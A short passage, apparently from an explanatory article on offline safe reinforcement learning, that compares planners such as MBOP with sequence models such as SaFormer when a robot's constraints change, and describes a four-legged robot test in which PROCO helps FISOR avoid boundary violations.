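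A planner has a clearer advantage when the kind of constraint changes. If the robot's owners put a fragile display in one corner of the arena, they can set a planner such as MBOP to avoid those positions. A sequence model trained only on hazard costs has no input for the new rule. The owners could relabel the old drives with a cost for entering the corner, as *SaFormer* does for its own constraints, but they would have to retrain the model. The planner still depends on accurate predictions near the corner, so adding the rule doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow it.

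The best evidence for models comes from datasets that contain no violations. In one of Xue and colleagues' tests, a four-legged robot had to run around a circle without crossing a boundary on either side, and its logs contained no crossings. On its own, FISOR classified every logged state as safe and produced many violations. With PROCO, it produced none and performed about as well as a version trained with many unsafe samples.

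The dynamics model generated transitions into dangerous states that were not in the logged data, which a method limited to logged transitions cannot do. Identifying those transitions as dangerous still required the written cost program.
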